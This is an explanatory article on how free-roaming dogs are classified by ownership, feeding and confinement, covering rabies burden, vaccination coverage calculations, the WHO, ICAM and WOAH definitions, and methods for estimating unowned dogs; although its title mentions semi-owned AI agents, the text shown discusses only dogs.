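# Owned, community and unowned free-roaming dogs, and the comparison with semi-owned AI agents

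## Why dogs are sorted by who controls them

A free-roaming dog is one that spends at least part of its time unsupervised and unconfined, whether or not it has an owner. The term covers both a farm dog that wanders between villages by day and sleeps in its owner's yard and a street dog that has never had an owner. Most of the world's dogs are probably free-roaming. *The Effectiveness of Dog Population Management*, a systematic review by Smith, Hartmann and colleagues (2019), puts the world total at about 700 million dogs and the free-roaming share at around 75%, or some 525 million.

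Both figures are imprecise. In *One billion dogs*, the ecologist Matthew Gompper describes earlier totals of 500 to 700 million as rough calculations. He extrapolated from hundreds of local estimates to reach 986,913,500, which he called "undoubtedly inexact". A guide from the University of Edinburgh uses the same 75% share with a total of at least 500 million. Writers seem to reuse the share whichever total they choose, which suggests that nobody has remeasured it. If the share is right, there are between 375 million and 740 million free-roaming dogs.

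### The rabies burden

Governments pay attention to these dogs mainly because of rabies, a viral infection of the brain and spinal cord that is almost always fatal once symptoms appear. It spreads through saliva, usually in a bite. A course of vaccine soon after the bite prevents the disease, but many victims live far from a clinic that stocks it or cannot pay for it. According to the World Health Organization (WHO) overview *Rabies*, the disease kills an estimated 59,000 people a year in more than 150 countries. About 95% of cases occur in Africa and Asia, about half of them in children under 15, and about 99% follow the bite of an infected dog. In total, dogs bite tens of millions of people a year, according to the World Veterinary Association (WVA) factsheet *Managing Free-Roaming Dogs*.

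The figure of 59,000 comes from *Estimating the Global Burden of Endemic Canine Rabies* (Hampson, Coudeville and colleagues, 2015). Few of the worst-affected countries count rabies deaths reliably, so the paper estimates them by multiplying the number of dog bites in each country by the chance that the biting dog was rabid, the chance that the victim went untreated, and the 19% chance that an untreated victim of a rabid dog develops the disease. The confidence interval is 25,000 to 159,000.

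WHO calls the estimate of 59,000 rabies deaths a year "likely a gross underestimate". The Global Burden of Disease project, which models causes of death worldwide, estimated only 13,300 for 2016, according to the review *Rabies elimination research*. *Estimating total human deaths from rabies* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used data on organ donors whose rabies was discovered only after transplantation. It estimated that China diagnosed only about 29% of its rabies deaths between 2015 and 2024, which supports WHO's suspicion of heavy undercounting. But its upper bound for all of India in 2023 was 2,227 deaths. That bound assumes that donors die of rabies as often as everyone else, and it would be too low if hospitals turn away donors with unexplained brain inflammation. The true toll could be several times smaller or larger than 59,000, but dogs' share of it is much less uncertain.

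Smith and colleagues list several problems besides rabies: other infections, road accidents, attacks on livestock and wildlife, and the poor health of many of the dogs.

### Feeding, confining and claiming

People influence a dog in three easily confused ways: they may feed it, confine it, or claim it, meaning that they say the dog is theirs and take responsibility for what it does. For a pet in a fenced garden, the same household does all three, and the distinction hardly matters.

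Now take a dog that lives beside a row of market stalls. The tea seller gives it bread in the morning, the butcher throws it scraps, children from the next street play with it, and at night it sleeps where it likes. Several people feed this dog and nobody confines it. If it bites a customer, the tea seller will say, quite truthfully, that it is not her dog. Such animals are common: WOAH, in *Stepping up dog population management to achieve rabies elimination*, notes that people frequently feed dogs that have no owner. (WOAH is the World Organisation for Animal Health, which sets international veterinary standards.)

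A dog can also be owned but not confined, like a watchdog whose devoted owner opens the gate every morning. A dog in a municipal shelter is fed and confined by staff but may have no owner. A passer-by cannot tell who owns, feeds or confines a dog by looking at it. *Dog Ecology and Demographics in Several Areas in the Philippines* notes that observers often mistake owned dogs on the street for unowned ones. It adds that growing evidence suggests most free-roaming dogs have owners and live on food that people give them directly, not on garbage.

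Confinement largely determines how many other dogs a dog meets, and so how far it could spread the virus. Feeding determines who can get close enough to hold the dog still for an injection. If someone claims the dog, there is a person for vaccinators to notify and for bite victims to hold responsible. Health bodies combine these factors in their formal categories, but not always in the same way.

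The dogs most likely to spread rabies are also the hardest to vaccinate. Hiby, KC and colleagues (2023), in *The Humane Management of Dog Populations and the Contribution to Rabies Elimination*, explain that free-roaming dogs have the most contact with other dogs, while campaigns most easily reach confined adult dogs whose owners bring them in. A programme that ignores these differences will therefore tend to use its vaccine where it does the least good.

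### The tools of control

Authorities and charities have three main tools. Mass vaccination means injecting as many dogs as possible in an area during a short campaign, usually once a year. Teams vaccinate dogs at fixed clinics, door to door or by catching them in the street. Sterilisation limits births. For street dogs, it usually means catch, neuter, vaccinate and return (CNVR), with each dog put back where it was caught. Removal takes dogs off the street permanently, either by killing them (culling) or by moving them to shelters, where staff find them homes, keep them for life or put them down.

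### How many dogs a campaign must vaccinate

The basic reproductive number of dog rabies, R0, is the average number of dogs that one rabid dog infects when none of the dogs around it is immune. If a share p of the dogs is immune, that share of the bites lands on immune dogs, and the rabid dog infects an average of only R0 × (1 − p) others. The outbreak shrinks when that number is below 1, which happens when p exceeds the critical share, 1 − 1/R0. If R0 is 1.5, the critical share is one third.

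Hampson, Dushoff and colleagues (2009), in *Transmission Dynamics and Prospects for the Elimination of Canine Rabies*, estimated R0 by tracing individual bites. Between 2002 and 2006 they followed up reports of rabid animals in two rural districts of Tanzania, Serengeti and Ngorongoro, and asked villagers which animal had bitten which. A rabid dog bit 2.15 other dogs on average, and 49% of the unvaccinated dogs it bit developed rabies, which gives an R0 of 1.05. The team treated this as a lower bound because they missed some bites, and two other methods gave 1.1 to 1.3. They also estimated R0 from the growth of outbreaks elsewhere in the world and got values between 1.05 and 1.85. They put the critical share between about 20% and 45%.

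Most later estimates are near that range, but some are higher. Hiby and colleagues give a typical R0 of 1 to 2. *Optimising rabies vaccination of dogs in India* cites 1.41 for the state of Tamil Nadu. *Optimizing dog population control strategies in Thailand using mathematical and economic modeling* uses 2.44, which raises the critical share to about 60%.

Even so, WHO and WOAH recommend that campaigns vaccinate at least 70% of dogs. Campaigns need this margin because vaccination coverage, the share of all dogs in an area that are vaccinated at a given time, starts to fall on the day the campaign ends, as vaccinated dogs die and unvaccinated puppies replace them. In a stable population, where births balance deaths, coverage after t years is the starting coverage multiplied by e^(−kt), where k is the yearly turnover rate. With a turnover rate of 0.5, coverage of 70% falls to about 55% after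 six months and to about 42% after a year (0.7 × e^−0.5), which is still above one third. If the vaccinators skip a year, coverage drops to about 26% by the end of the second year, and an outbreak can grow again.

The same calculation in reverse gives the coverage a yearly campaign must reach to keep the immune share above the critical level until the next campaign. The last column below assumes a turnover rate of 0.5 and vaccine protection that lasts the whole year.

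| R0 | Where the value comes from | Critical share | Coverage the campaign must reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Rural Tanzania | 17% | 27% |
| 1.41 | Tamil Nadu | 29% | 48% |
| 1.5 | Worked example | 33% | 55% |
| 1.85 | Highest outbreak estimate in the 2009 study | 46% | 76% |
| 2.44 | Thai model | 59% | 97% |

Under these assumptions, a yearly campaign that vaccinates 70% of dogs is enough for any R0 up to about 1.7. That is more than enough for most places where researchers have measured the spread of dog rabies, but too low for the highest estimates of R0.

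Coverage can fall faster in real populations than in the example. In the Tanzanian study, Hampson and colleagues also allowed for a dog population growing by up to 10% a year and for immunity that wore off after about three years on average. With those terms in the exponent, a critical share of 20% became a yearly target of 60%. They think the 70% rule, which grew out of field experience, became the consensus because it works for annual campaigns in almost every kind of dog population.

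*Effectiveness of community-based delivery of mass dog vaccination to prevent rabies* (Lankester, Lugelo and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that allows a direct check on the rate of decay, using surveys of dog-owning households in northern Tanzania over three years. Where teams visited each village once a year, average coverage fell from 46% in the first month to 29% in the twelfth, which implies a turnover rate of almost exactly 0.5. Coverage would have had to start at 61% to finish the year above 40%, the cautious end of the usual range for the critical share.

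Outbreaks can still happen when vaccination coverage stays above the critical share. Most rabid dogs infect one other dog or none, but a few bite many, so a single arrival can by chance start a cluster. In the 2009 study, villages with coverage above 70% had no outbreaks, while the largest and longest outbreaks were in villages below 20%. The study's simulations suggested that where infected dogs keep arriving from outside, coverage has to stay at 40% or more to keep the chance of an outbreak of ten or more cases below 5%. *Designing Programs for Eliminating Canine Rabies from Islands* used a model of the Indonesian island of Bali and found that once R0 passed 1.3 or 1.4, even yearly campaigns at 70% coverage no longer made eradication certain.

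The three tools act on different parts of this calculation. Vaccination raises the starting coverage. Sterilisation slows the fall in the immune share by reducing the number of unvaccinated puppies born. Killing raises the death rate and, unless the teams spare vaccinated dogs, removes immune dogs too. It could still help if a rabid dog infects fewer others where dogs are sparse, but the evidence on this conflicts. Serengeti district had about 9.4 dogs per square kilometre and Ngorongoro about 1.4, yet Hampson and colleagues found no significant difference in R0 between them. They acknowledged that, with so few epidemics, they could have missed a modest effect.

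*Higher free-roaming dog density sustains rabies virus transmission in Haiti* reaches the opposite view. It suggests replacing the flat 70% vaccination target with a local goal of fewer than ten unvaccinated free-roaming dogs per square kilometre, but warns against treating its result as a simple case for removing dogs. Evidence from Tanzania casts some doubt on this threshold, because rabies spread in two districts that were both already below it, although a district average can hide villages with many dogs. Smith and colleagues cite densities of up to 719 dogs per square kilometre in the Indian state of Maharashtra. At that density, the Haitian goal would mean vaccinating nearly 99% of the dogs.

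Average vaccination coverage across all dogs can mislead, whatever the target. Suppose a town has 1,000 dogs, of which 600 are confined and 400 roam. A campaign that vaccinates 540 of the confined dogs and 160 of the roaming ones reaches 70% coverage overall. But coverage is only 40% among the roaming dogs, which have most of the contact with other dogs. At an annual turnover rate of 0.5, that falls to about 24% a year after the campaign ends, well below the one third needed when R0 is 1.5.

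## How health bodies classify free-roaming dogs

In 1988 a WHO consultation on dog ecology published a grid that sorts dogs by how much they depend on people and how far people restrict their movement, to help rabies programmes decide which dogs to vaccinate first and how to reach them. Many countries had very little vaccine. Perry (1993), in *Dog ecology in eastern and southern Africa*, compared the doses that Kenya, Tanzania and Malawi had issued with the likely size of their dog populations, and estimated coverage of between 2.4% and 5%. A programme with so little vaccine cannot reach anywhere near 70% of all dogs, so it has to choose which ones to vaccinate.

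Researchers also knew little about dogs without owners. *Dog Ecology and Rabies Control*, a study from the same period, notes that most published information covered only owned dogs, whose numbers came from questionnaires and licensing records. The WHO grid does not mention owners.

### The WHO grid of 1988

Dependence means reliance on people for essential needs: food, shelter and companionship. Restriction means how far people keep a dog away from other dogs.

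| | Full restriction: kept apart from other dogs | Partial restriction: mixes with other dogs some of the time | No restriction: mixes with other dogs at all times |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full dependence:** people provide all its essential needs | Restricted dog | Family dog | No class |
| **Partial dependence:** people provide some of its needs | No class | Neighbourhood dog | Neighbourhood dog |
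| **No dependence:** people provide none of its needs | No class | No class | Feral dog |

Perry described what each class meant for a vaccination campaign. Restricted and family dogs live with people who can hold them for an injection, and the owners of restricted dogs can often pay a private vet. Neighbourhood dogs might take oral vaccine in baits left where dogs gather. Perry thought programmes should remove feral dogs if possible, and perhaps unvaccinated family dogs too. Perry called the framework "very simplistic" and expected each country to adapt it after studying its own dogs.

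Some of the empty cells describe dogs that can hardly exist, such as a locked-up dog that nobody feeds. The empty cell at the top right is more of a problem, because it leaves the grid with no name for a dog that gets everything it needs from one household and roams day and night. *The ecology and behavior of feral dogs* (Boitani, Francisci and colleagues, 2016) avoids this problem by allowing a family dog to be either partly restricted or entirely free to roam.

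In the grid, only what people give a dog on purpose counts. A free-roaming dog that lives off a rubbish tip relies on people for all its food, but because nobody means to feed it, it is feral in the grid, however tame it is. Boitani and colleagues would call it a stray, as they do all ownerless dogs that live around people, whether or not anyone feeds them on purpose.

People control a dog by feeding, confining and claiming it, and the grid covers only the first two. Despite its name, the "family dog" class does not require an owner. It requires only that people meet all the dog's needs and restrict it part of the time, which several households could do between them without any of them calling the dog theirs.

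The four classes reached a wider readership through *Guidelines for dog population management* (1990), a manual by WHO and the World Society for the Protection of Animals (WSPA), a welfare charity. Several countries based their animal birth control programmes on the manual, according to the report of a 2004 expert consultation (WHO, 2005).

### The meaning of "stray"

The 1988 consultation also recommended a much narrower use of the word "stray". Perry explains that WHO found the word misleading and wanted to reserve it for dogs "not in compliance with local regulations". A stray in this sense could be a feral dog, a lost or abandoned pet, or a family dog out for the afternoon. The word was no use to vaccinators, who would need to approach each of these differently. As a legal label, it also depends on where the dog is. A farm dog becomes a stray if it walks from a village without a leash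 rule into a town that has one.

The Philippine Anti-Rabies Act, in its *Definition of Terms*, describes a stray more narrowly, as a dog "leaving its Owner's place or premise" and no longer under the owner's effective control. Read literally, this excludes dogs born on the street, which have no owner's premises to leave.

Many researchers kept using "stray" for dogs without owners. Boitani and colleagues divide dogs into owned restricted, owned unrestricted, stray and feral, four classes they trace to a 1983 census of dogs in Italy. They built these classes to study how dogs live, while Perry's served a rabies programme. *Cave dogs around major urban areas of Arequipa, Peru, threaten rabies elimination*, a more recent study, counts both abandoned dogs and dogs born on the street as strays and keeps feral dogs separate. *Coexistence of Diversified Dog Socialities and Territorialities in the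 City of Concepción*, a study from Chile, counts as strays some dogs that expect food from particular households whose residents deny owning them.

Until 2022, WOAH counted owned dogs as strays whenever they were loose. A figure for "stray dogs" can therefore cover dogs that break a local rule, dogs without owners or all dogs on the street, and the totals may be very different. Boitani and colleagues say studies are hard to compare partly because definitions vary.

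### From dependence to ownership

WHO's own later advice did not keep to the four classes. The dog-control passages in the 2005 report refer to "ownerless dogs" and to groups defined by "confinement levels or other parameters". They recommend oral vaccine for places with many ownerless dogs, whereas Perry had suggested it for neighbourhood dogs.

The clearest break came from the International Companion Animal Management Coalition (ICAM), an alliance of welfare and veterinary organisations that included WSPA. ICAM's *Humane Dog Population Management Guidance*, first published in 2007, credits the 1990 manual but classifies dogs differently, first by whether they are confined or roaming and then by whether they have an owner. This gives three categories: owned dogs with restricted movements, owned dogs allowed to roam, and unowned dogs.

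ICAM considers a dog owned if someone, when asked, will say "That's my dog". This includes "loose" ownership, which may amount to no more than feeding a street dog now and then. If more than one person claims the dog, ICAM calls it a community dog.

Feeding was thus no longer a separate criterion but one of the things an owner might do. The change suited ICAM's aim of dealing with the sources of roaming dogs as well as the dogs already on the street. A vaccinator may only need to know who feeds a dog, but a programme trying to prevent the next litter needs to know whether an owner is letting an unsterilised dog roam, so that it can try to persuade that person to have the dog sterilised.

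The 2019 update of ICAM's *Humane Dog Population Management Guidance* sorts dogs outside shelters into five groups: owned confined, owned roaming, owned but lost, community owned, and unowned. "Community owned" is now a separate group, counted as a form of ownership. Dogs move between groups as owners lose or abandon them and new people adopt them. ICAM gives the example of a programme that catches and kills unowned dogs without addressing why people abandoned them, which removes the dogs now on the street but does nothing to prevent others from replacing them.

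### Chapter 7.7 of the WOAH code

WOAH publishes its standards for governments in the Terrestrial Animal Health Code, and chapter 7.7 covers dogs. The chapter dates from 2009, when WOAH still used its French initials, OIE. It was then called *Stray dog population control*, and its aim was "to deal with stray and feral dogs". The code's glossary defined a stray as any dog "not under direct control by a person or not prevented from roaming", and listed three types: owned dogs that were loose at a given time, free-roaming dogs with no owner, and feral dogs that had "reverted to the wild state".

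In 2019, OIE decided to revise the chapter to fit the international goal of ending human deaths from dog rabies by 2030. The expert group's report on governments' comments, OIE (2021), shows the old definition struck out and replaced with "free-roaming dog". The group preferred the new term because it describes a dog's behaviour and "does not imply ownership status". One commenter objected that the revision would dilute the focus on strays. The group replied that owned dogs often live alongside strays and add to their numbers, so a chapter about strays alone would miss part of the cause. ICAM made the same argument, and its scientific coordinator, Elly Hiby, chaired the group.

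Member countries adopted the new chapter, "Dog population management", on 26 May 2022. *Global veterinary body gives support for humane dog population management* (2022), by the International Coalition for Animal Welfare (ICFAW), welcomed the end of a "somewhat myopic" concern with the dogs currently on the street. ICFAW, which had commented on the draft, called the update "evolution and not revolution". That seems fair, since the list of recommended measures hardly changed.

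OIE's *Glossary* (2022) gives the current definitions. A free-roaming dog is any dog "without direct human supervision or control", whether or not it has an owner, including feral dogs. An owned dog is one "for which a person claims responsibility". This is a little stricter than ICAM's test, because a person might say "That's my dog" and still refuse to pay for what it does. The glossary has no entry for stray, unowned or community dogs.

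The old chapter said that a "person" could mean several individuals, a household or an organisation, so a residents' association could plainly be an owner. WOAH's current chapter, *Dog population management*, also drops that definition. It mentions community dogs only in the article on CNVR, which presents the method as a way to control breeding among unowned dogs and then refers to "dogs cared for by the community". Elsewhere, in its appeal to step up dog management, WOAH refers to dogs that "belong to a household or a community". WOAH's *Self-Assessment and Monitoring System for Dog Population Management*, a questionnaire for local authorities, lists "CNVR community dogs" and plain CNVR as separate answers without explaining the difference.

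### The three groups in vaccination surveys

Vaccination planners often need only three groups: owned confined dogs, owned free-roaming dogs and community dogs. These roughly match whether a team can reach a dog at a clinic, at its owner's door or in the street. They also match how researchers count dogs. Interviewers can ask households how many dogs they own and whether they let them out, but researchers have to look in the street for dogs that no household claims.

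WOAH's chapter describes the street method, mark-resight. A team marks some dogs, for example with a collar or paint, and later counts how many of the dogs it sees are marked. The estimated population is the number of marked dogs divided by the marked share of the dogs seen. Perry and colleagues used this method in a crowded, low-income suburb of Nairobi. During a vaccination campaign they put a nylon collar on every vaccinated dog, and a week later they counted dogs with and without collars. They estimated that the suburb had 580 to 635 dogs and that the campaign had vaccinated 68% to 75% of them, which implies about 430 collars. If 71% of the dogs in the street had collars, for example, the total would be 430 / 0.71, or about 606.

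The method assumes that dogs with and without marks are equally easy to see. Dogs that avoid people are likely to be harder to vaccinate and to spot. Where there are many of them, the estimated population is too low and the estimated coverage too high. For this reason, WHO's 2005 report recommends marking dogs in towns individually, or with different marks for different groups. It also suggests combining street counts with questionnaires.

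Combining the two methods gives an estimate of the dogs that nobody claims. Suppose interviewers in a town find 250 owned dogs that roam, and a street survey estimates that 400 dogs roam in total. The other 150 have no declared owner. If the street estimate were 10% too high or too low, that figure would be off by 40 dogs, or more than a quarter. The unclaimed dogs also include community dogs, feral dogs, recently abandoned dogs and dogs whose owners denied having them. To separate these groups, researchers have to ask local people about individual dogs, which works only where residents recognise them.

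Not all surveys use the same three groups. *Sociodemographic and Dog‐Management Factors Associated With Free‐Roaming Dogs*, a study in Nigeria and Sierra Leone, groups dogs by confinement alone: fully confined, partly confined, and spending no time in a home. It then merges the last two groups for analysis because partly confined dogs also move about without restriction. That is reasonable for a study of roaming, but the merged figure doesn't show how many of the roaming dogs have a home.

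### Are community dogs owned?

The classifications differ most over community dogs. Smith and colleagues divide dogs into owned and unowned, and count a community dog as owned because an owned dog "may have one or more owner". In their scheme unowned dogs may also depend on people for food, so being fed does not make a dog owned. *Mixed methods to evaluate knowledge, attitudes and practices (KAP) towards rabies*, a study of Moramanga district in Madagascar, likewise classes free-roaming guard dogs as owned, whether they belong to one person or to a community. *Diverse human dimensions affect the management of public and animal health impacts*, on Australia, also accepts that communities can own dogs.

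WOAH's chapter puts dogs that a community cares for under a measure for unowned dogs. The WVA factsheet has no category for them. It divides free-roaming dogs into lost or abandoned pets, dogs whose owners let them roam, and feral dogs. *Companion and free-ranging Bali dogs* describes caretakers who give a dog food, medical help and sometimes shelter but do not regard themselves as its owners. A survey that relied on these caretakers' answers would record the dog as unowned.

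The choice can greatly change a town's figures. Suppose 120 of the 150 unclaimed dogs in the example above have regular caregivers and 30 have none. If community dogs count as owned, 30 of the 400 roaming dogs (7.5%) are unowned. If they count as unowned, the figure is 150 (37.5%). An official who saw only the lower figure might spend the whole budget on persuading owners to keep their dogs in, while the higher figure would be a reason to train dog catchers.

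Community dogs can reasonably be counted as either owned or unowned. Counting them as owned draws attention to people who might bring them to a vaccinator, while counting them as unowned makes clear that nobody has agreed to be responsible for them. It is less clear that the distinction matters to the dogs. The Bali researchers compared the personality traits of 38 free-ranging dogs with those of 22 dogs that were attached to a house but not restricted. They found no difference and merged the groups. With so few dogs, they could easily have missed a small difference, and they did not study feral dogs.

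### Four hard cases

Four hypothetical dogs illustrate why the choice of classification matters. The first is a guard dog whose owner feeds it and lets it out every morning. The second gets food from five households, none of which calls it theirs. The third lives on a campus and eats scraps from students, and a charity has sterilised and vaccinated it and notched its ear to mark it as sterilised. The fourth was left behind a month ago when the family that owned it moved away.

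| Classification | Guard dog loose by day | Dog that five households feed | Ear-notched campus dog | Dog abandoned last month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO grid, 1988 | Family dog | Neighbourhood dog, or no class if the households meet all its needs | Neighbourhood dog | Neighbourhood dog if someone feeds it, otherwise feral dog |
| Boitani and colleagues | Owned unrestricted | Stray | Stray | Stray |
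| ICAM, 2007 | Owned, allowed to roam | Unowned, unless someone claims it | Unowned, unless someone claims it | Unowned |
| OIE, 2009 to 2022 | Stray while it is loose | Stray with no owner | Stray with no owner | Stray with no owner |
| ICAM, 2019 | Owned roaming | Community owned | Community owned | Unowned |
| WOAH, since 2022 | Owned and free-roaming | Unowned and free-roaming | Unowned and free-roaming | Unowned and free-roaming |
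| Smith and colleagues | Owned | Owned, as a community dog | Owned, as a community dog | Unowned |
| Three survey groups | Owned free-roaming | Community dog | Community dog | No group of its own |

The guard dog is the easiest to classify. Every system treats it as a household's dog except the OIE's old one, which counted it as a stray by day and an ordinary watchdog by night.

Under the WHO grid, the dog that five households feed is a neighbourhood dog if their food is only part of what it lives on. If the households begin to meet all its needs and it still roams freely, it no longer fits any category in the grid, even though it gets better care. Under ICAM's 2007 test, its class changes as soon as one resident claims to own it. Whether someone claims a dog may depend on who is asking and why. Someone who has fed a dog for years may well claim it when a vet offers free injections but deny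 owning it after it bites a neighbour.

The campus dog is harder to classify than the table suggests. OIE's old chapter recommended permanent marks such as microchips, partly because they allowed "identification of a level of 'ownership'" by the organisation that had sterilised the dog. The current chapter still recommends permanent marks, to show that a dog has been sterilised and to track its vaccinations and treatment, but it no longer mentions ownership as a reason. An ear notch was always weak evidence of ownership, because it shows catchers that they can leave the dog alone, but not which charity treated it or when it was last vaccinated against rabies.

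WOAH's texts classify abandoned dogs inconsistently. Under the glossary, an abandoned dog is unowned because nobody now claims responsibility for it. But the chapter also states that an owner should accept responsibility for the whole of the dog's life "or until a subsequent owner is found". By that standard, whoever abandoned the dog is still responsible for it. ICAM's 2007 guidance is also inconsistent. Its diagram of the dog population lists abandoned dogs under owned dogs, but the definition in the text would make them unowned.

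### What the classifications leave out

None of these classifications records whether a dog is vaccinated, although vaccination affects rabies risk more than who feeds the dog. The vaccinated campus dog falls into the same class as an unvaccinated dog that lives on the same scraps. Planners therefore need a separate record of vaccinated dogs to see where rabies could spread.

They also give no guidance on who may make decisions about a dog. According to Smith and colleagues, CNVR teams in some places have sterilised owned free-roaming dogs against their owners' wishes. WOAH warns that free sterilisation for street dogs may tempt owners who cannot afford a vet to let their dogs roam.

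The most serious omission is liability. WOAH expects owners to reduce the harm their dogs do to public health, and ICAM's 2007 guidance gives them a duty to minimise the risk to the public. Neither organisation explains how that duty is divided when several people claim the same dog, or who takes it on when nobody does. ICAM makes governments responsible for managing dog populations, which is a different task from compensating people whom dogs have bitten. WOAH's chapter refers to an "ethical responsibility" towards dogs that applies "even in the absence of ownership", but this concerns the dogs' health and welfare, and no particular person bears it.

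WOAH's questionnaire asks local authorities how much compensation injured people received in a year, but not who paid it or on what legal ground. If a dog fed by five households bites a child, the parents cannot tell from its classification whom to ask for compensation. That depends on national law, and India is one of the few countries whose rules define community animals.

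## Owned dogs that roam

Responsibility for a free-roaming dog's bite is easiest to assign when one household claims the dog. In many places, most dogs on the street have an owner who lets them out. *Determinants of Vaccination Coverage and Consequences for Rabies Control in Bali, Indonesia* (Arief, Hampson and colleagues, 2017) is based on interviews with 10,352 dog-owning households in 2011 and 2012, which recorded 17,376 dogs. Owners let 66% of the dogs roam, from 29% in urban areas to 92% in rural ones.

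Many owners keep these dogs as guards. In Kalambabakali, a farming area in southern Zambia, 98% of dog-owning households surveyed kept dogs for guarding and fewer than 1% kept them as pets (Kaneko, Omori and colleagues, 2021, *Domestic dog demographics and estimates of canine vaccination coverage*). In northern Namibia, about 90% of survey respondents kept dogs to guard property, and about 90% let them roam (Tenzin, Hikufe and colleagues, 2024, *Dog ecology and rabies knowledge, attitude and practice (KAP)*).

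### Tracing owners one dog at a time

The surest way to find out whether a dog has an owner is to ask the people who live around it. In *Dog Ecology and Rabies Knowledge of Owners and Non-Owners in Sanur*, Hiby, Agustina and colleagues (2018) did this for every dog they could find in three neighbouring villages in a crowded tourist area of Bali. From May 2016 to May 2017, a team of about ten people searched every street and asked each dog-owning household about its neighbours' dogs. When a dog seemed to have no owner, they checked with people living or working nearby. They also photographed each dog, because two households may claim the same animal and a loosely owned dog can look unowned when it is out.

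The team recorded 6,009 dogs, of which 200 (3.3%) had no identifiable owner. The 200 included dogs that local people looked after, so community dogs count as unowned in this census. The team probably missed some dogs, and unowned dogs were more likely to be missed because no household would have reported them. But even if the team missed as many unowned dogs as it found, the share would have been only 6.4%.

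Unowned dogs made up a larger share of the dogs on the street than of all dogs. About 19% of the Sanur dogs, or more than 1,100, roamed for most of the day, so roughly one in six of the dogs loose for that long had no owner. Many others probably roamed for part of the day, but the survey would have missed them because interviewers asked only how owners confined a dog for most of it.

### Estimating unowned dogs from collars

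Few programmes can afford a year-long census. A cheaper method, like the Nairobi study, uses the marks that vaccinators put on dogs, but adds a household survey to estimate how many dogs have no owner.

Suppose that interviewers find 1,000 owned dogs in a town, and that vaccinators have vaccinated and collared 700 of them. Owners brought all of these dogs, so no unowned dog has a collar. A team then counts dogs in the streets and finds collars on 60% of them. If U is the number of unowned dogs, the town has 1,000 + U dogs in total, and:

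700 / (1,000 + U) = 0.6

The total is therefore 700 / 0.6, or about 1,167, and U is about 167. Coverage is 70% among owned dogs but 60% among all dogs.

Researchers often use the Chapman estimate, a slightly different formula that is less biased when the street team sees few marked dogs. Meunier, Gibson and colleagues (2019) used it in the Indian state of Goa in *A comparison of population estimation techniques for individually unidentifiable free-roaming dogs*. The estimated total is (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1, where n₁ is the number of marked dogs, n₂ is the number the street team sees, and m is the number of those that have marks. If the street team in the example saw 200 dogs, 120 of them with collars, the estimate would be 1,163 instead of 1,167.

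Both formulas assume that dogs do not enter or leave the area between marking and counting, and that they keep their marks. As in the Nairobi study, they also assume that all dogs are equally easy to see, which is untrue when owners shut some of them in. Suppose the same town has no unowned dogs, but owners keep 250 collared dogs at home during the count while all 300 uncollared dogs are out. The team finds collars on 450 of 750 dogs, again 60%, so the formula again gives 167 unowned dogs when there are none. Owners who vaccinate their dogs may well be the ones who keep them in. In Bali, Arief and colleagues found that 90% of confined owned dogs were vaccinated, against 80% of roaming ones.

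Confinement distorts the result even when owners keep in vaccinated and unvaccinated dogs at the same rate. If there are 167 unowned dogs, all outside, and owners keep in half of their collared dogs and half of the others, the team finds collars on 350 of the 667 dogs outside, or 52.5%. The formula then gives 333 unowned dogs, twice the true number.

Kaneko and colleagues corrected for this in Zambia. They sprayed paint on vaccinated dogs, drove along the main roads the morning after the campaign to count dogs with and without paint, and then visited households to ask which dogs their owners confined. Their model expects the following share of marked dogs in the street:

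(1 − c₁)V / [(1 − c₁)V + (1 − c₂)W + U]

V is the number of vaccinated owned dogs and W the number of unvaccinated ones. c₁ and c₂ are the shares of each group that owners confine. The model treats unowned dogs as never confined. *Comparing vaccination coverage and dog population demographics* describes how researchers in Uganda used a similar combination of street walks and household interviews, which an earlier team had piloted in N'Djamena, Chad.

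The correction depends on what owners report. *Estimation of free-roaming domestic dog population size* converts their answers into the probability that a dog was confined during the count: 1 if it never roamed, 0 if it always did, 0.5 if it was out for a few hours a day, and between 0.75 and 1 if it roamed only at night. These values are rough, and where there are few unowned dogs, a small error in the values can matter more than the number of unowned dogs.

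Lost collars also inflate the estimate of unowned dogs. A dog without a collar may have no owner, may have an owner who did not vaccinate it, or may have lost its collar. *Domestic dog demographic structure and dynamics relevant to rabies control planning* allowed for all three possibilities in the Tanzanian city of Iringa. In the example above, if one collar in 20 falls off before the count, the share of collared dogs drops from 60% to 57% and the estimate of unowned dogs rises from 167 to 228.

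In Bali, an extreme case, owners told Arief and colleagues that 83.6% of their dogs were vaccinated, but only 30.9% of the dogs in the street had a vaccination collar. By the simple formula, these figures would imply almost 30,000 unowned dogs alongside the 17,376 owned ones. The street counts rule this out, because the median was 17 roaming dogs per subvillage, fewer than the roughly 28 expected from owned dogs alone. Arief and colleagues thought many dogs had lost their collars, and could not tell which of the dogs they saw were unowned.

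Even careful counts vary considerably from day to day. In Goa, Meunier and colleagues had the same surveyor ride every street of each zone at the same time on two consecutive days. The first day's counts gave an estimate of 6,439 dogs and the second day's gave 3,966. Neither day's confidence interval came close to the other day's estimate, so the published intervals understate the real uncertainty.

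### Ownership shares in six places

The Dog Welfare Project's *Assessing Dog Population Estimation Methods to Improve Rabies Vaccination Strategies in Guatemala* recommends combining household surveys with street counts in most places, as does WHO's 2005 report. Street counts alone are especially misleading where many owned dogs roam, according to the review *Free-roaming dog populations and movement methodologies for global rabies elimination*.

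Two other studies used both methods, at least in part. *Rabies vaccinations at the rural–urban divide* (Chazya, Mulenga and colleagues, 2025) evaluated campaigns in Lusaka, Zambia's capital, and the rural district of Itezhi-tezhi. *The Ilocos Norte Communities against Rabies Exposure Elimination Project in the Philippines* (Valenzuela, Jayme and colleagues, 2017) described a programme in a mostly rural province of about 590,000 people.

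| Place and year | Source | Method | Dogs with an owner | Dogs without an owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanur, Bali, 2016–17 | Hiby and colleagues | Census of every dog, checked with neighbours | 5,809 (96.7%) | 200 (3.3%) |
| Kalambabakali, Zambia, 2016 | Kaneko and colleagues | Household survey and count of paint-marked dogs | About 94% to 99% | 0.01 to 0.06 for each owned dog |
| Lusaka (2022) and Itezhi-tezhi (2021), Zambia | Chazya and colleagues | Household surveys, with street counts in Lusaka only | All: 65% roaming, 35% confined | None found |
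| Northern Namibia, 2021 | Tenzin and colleagues | Household survey only | 93% "owned but free-roaming" | Not counted |
| Guatemala, 16 communities, published 2022 | Dog Welfare Project | Household surveys and street counts | 87% rural, 85% semi-urban, 94% urban | Community dogs: 13% rural, 15% semi-urban, 7% urban |
| Ilocos Norte, Philippines, 2016 | Valenzuela and colleagues | Household survey and street counts | 217,469 (78%), 53% of them roaming | 61,222 (22%) |

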